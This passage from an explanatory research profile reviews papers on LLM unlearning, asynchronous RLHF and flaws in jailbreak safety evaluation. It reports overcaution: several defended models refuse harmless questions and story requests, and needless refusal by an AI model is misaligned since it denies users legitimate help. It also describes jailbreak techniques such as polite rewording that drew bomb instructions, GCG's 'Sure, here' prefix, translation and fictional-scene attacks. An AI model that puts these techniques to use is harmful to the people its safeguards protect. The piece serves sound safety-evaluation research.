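NPO also lowered the probability of words from the forgotten answers in unrelated Wikipedia passages, by 0.12 on average, while the collapse method had almost no systematic effect on them. A model that has forgotten that a certain person is a dentist should still be able to use the word "dentist" elsewhere.

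The table shows the models' accuracy on three general tests before and after unlearning by collapse. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 76.2% → 68.9% | 44.6% → 42.8% | 41.7% → 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% → 72.3% | 43.7% → 43.4% | 60.4% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.5% → 84.2% | 60.8% → 60.3% | 71.5% → 69.3% |

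Scholten and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is fair except for Phi-1.5 on ARC-Easy. Some of the loss may come from first teaching the models the TOFU data. Unlearning took about 20 minutes for the Llama model and 200 for Gemma on one high-end graphics processor.

Afterwards, the models may invent an answer, produce gibberish or output that the information isn't available, and the Llama model often collapsed to giving empty responses. The reward function doesn't penalise any of this. A company would probably want a clear refusal, and the team suggests designing a reward for that.

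The paper shows that the models stop giving the information, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone from their parameters. The team left it to future work to test adversarial attacks and try teaching the models the facts again. This is a notable gap because three of the four authors had worked on *Soft Prompt Threats*, whose full title in ML Anthology lists unlearning as one of the targets of attacks on embeddings.

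### Learning from older answers

Xhonneux's other paper from this period is about efficiency, not safety. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues looked for a faster way to do reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make assistants helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model learns to produce answers that score higher. Xhonneux, the third of six authors, helped to run the text summarisation experiments and write the paper.

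Normally the model generates a batch of answers, learns from it and only then generates the next. Generating and learning run best on different software, but if each has its own processors, one group sits idle while the other works. In the asynchronous version, one group generates new answers while the other trains the model on the previous batch. The model therefore always learns from answers by a slightly older version of itself, which researchers call off-policy learning.

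Outdated answers are less useful for training because they are scored even though the model might no longer produce them. To measure the effect, the team had models summarise Reddit posts and varied $N$, the number of updates between fresh batches of answers. With PPO, the standard training method, one and two updates gave similar results, but the summaries got worse as $N$ rose towards 64.

Online DPO coped best. For each prompt, the model generates two answers, the reward model picks the better one, $y^+$, and training increases

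$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^-$ is the worse answer and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CAPO compares a safe answer with a harmful one in much the same way. Online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$.

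One possible reason was that it generates two answers per prompt, while PPO generates one. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by training a model only on the better of two answers, and that model also got much worse with outdated answers. They concluded that the benefit may come from the contrast between a good and a bad answer. Larger language models also tolerated outdated answers better, but using a larger reward model didn't improve this tolerance.

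They then compared the two ways of training on larger tasks, using online DPO for both. The chatbot's score is how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones, and the mathematics score is the share of GSM8K problems solved.

| | Chatbot (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | Mathematics (Rho, 1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Synchronous | 57.2% | 52.2% |
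| Asynchronous | 57.2% | 52.6% |
| Time saved | 38% | 41% |

The paper's summary gives speed-ups of about 40% for the chatbot and 70% for mathematics, but the first figure is the reduction in running time and the second is the increase in speed. The table shows that the time saved was nearly the same in both cases, so there is little support in these numbers for the paper's suggestion that the method may suit reasoning tasks even better. The team also expected well-optimised synchronous software to beat their own set-up, so the result shows that the approach works but not how much a large company would save.

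The Allen Institute for AI has since used a version of the method to train its open model Tülu 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains asynchronous training with a diagram based on one in the paper. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes asynchronous training as increasingly central to training LLMs at scale.

Outdated answers remain a problem for other common training methods. These methods weight each old answer to correct for how much the model has changed, and Huang and colleagues found that a few answers can get weights so large that they dominate the update. Their remedy, which includes learning more slowly when this happens, kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method that learns from older answers can match or beat GRPO,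 a popular method that uses fresh ones, on competition mathematics and programming.

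## What do Xhonneux and their co-authors say is wrong with safety testing?

Xhonneux co-wrote two position papers (papers that argue for a view rather than present a new method) on how researchers test the safety of LLMs. Xhonneux is fourth of seven authors on one and second of six on the other, so these are joint views, and the papers don't show who contributed which argument. The criticism dates back to Xhonneux's own 2024 paper on continuous attacks.

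### Refusals that the usual tests missed

A chat assistant receives every message inside a chat template, a set of markers that shows the model who is speaking and when to answer. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers were testing safety with the template but usefulness without it, although a real provider can't use the template only for harmful requests. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still do well on multiple-choice tests of usefulness.

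R2D2's model had this problem. It scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly more than the undefended Zephyr, but with the template it answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests. The team then put 5,700 MMLU questions into the template. R2D2's model refused 308 of them, and the undefended models refused none. The team's own CAT-trained Zephyr model refused 217, although it had answered almost all of the 40 harmless requests. The other three CAT models in this test refused between 5 and 20.

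Refusal also depended on whether the request was a command or a question. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one if the user began with "Could you please". The same rewording got it to explain how to build a bomb. Xhonneux and colleagues blamed the training data, since HarmBench and similar datasets consist largely of commands such as "Tell me" and "Give instructions".

They therefore rewrote HarmBench's requests politely. The undefended Zephyr complied with 52.5% of the polite versions, the R2D2 model with 12.5% and the CAT version with none. The CAPO version of Gemma complied with 10%, and the undefended Gemma with 5%. The classifier that judged the answers missed several harmful ones, so the true rates may be higher.

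### The case for simpler tests

In February 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on LLMs could repeat a decade of mistakes from image recognition. In 2014, researchers reported that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Many others proposed defences, but later tests broke more than 50 of those published at leading conferences. Many of these failed against standard attacks that were already available when the defences were published.

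The paper sorts threats by the attacker's goals and capabilities. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, the attacker wants to cause the largest possible change in the output:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

$C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the output changes. Any attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack might do more damage, while a mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound. For images, $C(x)$ usually allows a small change to each pixel, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures only whether the label changed. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, and nobody has an agreed measure of how harmful a text is.

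The attacker's capabilities are their knowledge of the model, the changes they can make and the computing power they have. Schwinn and colleagues prefer tests that give the attacker full access to the model, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

They have three main complaints. First, definitions of success are vague. HarmBench, for example, combines copyright violations with other harms in one score, though some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. Second, results are hard to reproduce because they depend on many software details and often on another LLM as judge. Third, academics put too much effort into breaking the newest commercial models. After GCG's developers showed in 2023 that their attacks worked on such models, some companies updated their models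 to resist the attacks. Outsiders can't tell whether the models themselves became more robust or the companies just added a filter.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that researchers also work on narrower problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect easily. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when given a hidden phrase, and researchers could compare how well their attacks extract the key. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period so that academics can study them.

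The paper discusses the objection that success on narrow problems may not carry over to real attacks. For example, image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours changed. The paper also cites Xhonneux's finding about politeness in support, because people found that weakness by talking to the models after automated attacks had missed it. A narrow test would also ignore the filters and monitoring that surround the model in real products.

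The authors promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. As of late 2026, they don't seem to have posted such a review on the preprint site arXiv.

### Noise at each stage of a test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues followed in March 2025 with a more practical paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They went through a typical safety test stage by stage and measured some of the errors.

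The first problem is that the datasets are small, commonly with 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many teams use only part of a dataset and often don't explain how they chose it.

To show how this can blur a comparison, Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's report that its o1 model was both safer than its rivals and less prone to needless refusals. They estimated the results from a chart. On XSTest's harmless requests, o1 responded correctly to 232 of 250 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly the difference to expect from chance:

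$$z=\frac{0.928-0.888}{\sqrt{0.908\times0.092\times\left(\frac1{250}+\frac1{250}\right)}}\approx1.55$$

Here 0.908 is the two models' combined rate. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 12% of the time, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. On 313 harmful requests, o1's lead was significant ($p\approx0.004$) when an automated judge marked the answers. When people marked them, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the lead was no longer significant ($p\approx0.38$). Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's conclusion, but only because the company also had larger private test sets.

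Attack software is another source of noise. Llama 2 begins each answer with a whitespace token. The team's version of GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when it accounted for this token and 63% when it didn't. Against Llama 3.1, GCG succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests under settings that a careful researcher might choose, and on 47% without the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Papers also compare attacks that use very different amounts of computation.

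Many attacks try to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here". Models differ in how naturally they use that phrase, so some look safer than they are. A model that begins this way may still refuse.

When the model then generates an answer, most tests always take the most likely next token. Real chatbots choose with some randomness, so they may give a harmful answer on a later try. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly marking at least one of 100 safe answers.

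Finally, the judges disagree. When Beyer and colleagues gave about 5.3 million answers to two popular automated judges, the gap between the two resulting attack success rates varied widely, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. At least one judge must therefore often be wrong, and the choice of judge can change which defence looks best.

Their advice follows from these problems:

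- Report confidence intervals and use the full dataset for the main results.
- Keep training and test data separate.
- Compare attacks at the same cost or the same success rate.
- Sample several answers and use more than one judge.
- Check about 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence.
- Always report needless refusals alongside safety.

They also want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice.

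Xhonneux and their co-authors acknowledge several counterarguments. Small tests let groups with little computing power try out ideas, and 50 requests are enough to show that an attack nearly always works. Automated judges are improving and may be the only practical option at scale. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard measures were flawed. These are good reasons to allow small exploratory studies, but they are of little help in choosing between two defences with similar scores.

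Xhonneux's two position papers partly conflict. Schwinn and colleagues want simpler datasets and suggest scoring attacks by how likely they make the model to reply agreeably. Beyer and colleagues complain that datasets are too simple and that an agreeable opening is a poor guide to harm. Both can be right if researchers use realistic tests to judge whether a model is safe, and use simple tests only to compare methods of finding attacks, not as evidence of safety.

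### What others have found

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They looked at six areas, including attempts to make models forget information, and argued that the problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are more pessimistic about existing defences, arguing that methods such as latent adversarial training, the one most similar to CAT, have no formal basis for calculating how secure they are.

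Rando and colleagues think papers meant to advance scientific understanding should study simplified, well-defined problems. They also think it is useful for other papers to demonstrate a real danger, even if nobody can measure it precisely. This division seems sensible, and it partly answers the objection that simple tests are unrealistic.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) support Xhonneux's observation about phrasing. In *Intent Laundering*, they found that HarmBench and AdvBench, another popular dataset, overuse phrases such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would probably avoid. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-copies of others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Such duplicates make a small test set effectively even smaller. HarmBench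 had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added to the evidence against automated judges in *Safer or Luckier?*. They tested 11 LLMs as judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98%. This could matter for CAT because its standard refusal begins with "Sorry".

Schwinn is the corresponding author of *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was a hard one, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary refusals. But people considered just 1,437 of those answers harmful, or 22%, so a large share of the apparent successes were false alarms. (The paper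 swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the counts are clear.)

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared three ways of judging whether each of eight attacks succeeds. The first counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second uses a trained classifier, and the third has the LLM Qwen3 judge the answers using detailed instructions. The table gives success rates for five of the attacks, averaged over three models.

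| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the methods and last under the third. One reason is that models often just translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so the table shows how much the methods' results differ but not which method is best.

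They also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any attack. Qwen3, which judged the answers, labelled at least one as harmful for half of the requests. Some of these labels may be wrong, but the result supports the advice to sample more than one answer.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the effort an attack takes in arithmetic operations instead of queries. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so a 200-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 trillion. Their main measure is the average number of operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

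This measure can distinguish models that otherwise look similar. With up to ten attempts, an attack using ready-made templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested and 94% of requests to the largest. Reaching a 50% success rate took 8.2 trillion operations for the small model and 22.8 trillion for the large one. The measure is also a practical way to compare attacks given the same amount of computation. It doesn't include human effort, though, and someone who thinks of a clever rewording may need very little computation.

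Beyer, Schwinn, Günnemann and others released *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 12 attacks that also tests whether models refuse harmless requests and records how much computation each attack uses. It addresses several of the complaints if other researchers use it. Beyer and colleagues note that many teams still write their own software because they find shared toolboxes inflexible or unreliable.

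### Do Xhonneux's own experiments meet these standards?

Xhonneux and their co-authors meet some of these standards in their own work. In their 2024 paper, they used open models and public code, tried several kinds of attack and measured needless refusals, which few papers on defences did. They also ran a check with an unlimited attack, which Schwinn and colleagues note is a standard way to catch faulty evaluations in image research.

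But Beyer and colleagues, including Xhonneux, cite its 40 harmful requests as an example of a very small sample. The main results have no confidence intervals, and most rely on a single automated judge.

Testing on 40 requests is enough to support some claims but not others. On Gemma, CAT cut GCG's successes from 28 of the 40 requests to 2, a difference far too large to be chance. With CAPO, GCG succeeded on 7. The calculation used above for o1 gives $p\approx0.08$ for the difference between CAT and CAPO, so the test can't establish which is better. Even if a model resisted the attack on all 40 requests, its true failure rate could still be almost 9%.

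Some attacks, such as GCG, try to make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here's". A model that avoids this phrase is also harder to attack this way, whether or not it has become safer in general. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained with CAT was extremely unlikely to begin with the phrase, even when asked for a harmless blog post about software. Its training had probably taught it to avoid the phrase. This may be part of why CAT did better against GCG than against PAIR, which depends less on a fixed opening.

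The later work follows the advice more closely. The red flag token experiments use a larger test set, and the unlearning study uses repeated sampling.

### Risks of the defences themselves

Because of the risk of overconfidence, Xhonneux and colleagues call for more extensive testing of LLMs by people trying to break them. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that technical methods alone can solve the problem. They want the public to know the limits of these models so that companies don't deploy them irresponsibly in critical applications.

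The other risk is censorship, because an operator could replace the harmful examples in CAT's training data with criticism of a government or a company. The 2024 paper acknowledges that operators could use the method to stop a model from saying things they dislike, harmful or not. Beyer and colleagues recognise the same danger but treat the choice of rules as a separate question from how well a model follows them. That distinction is useful for research, but it doesn't protect against an operator who chooses bad rules. If the method works, users would also find those rules harder to get around.
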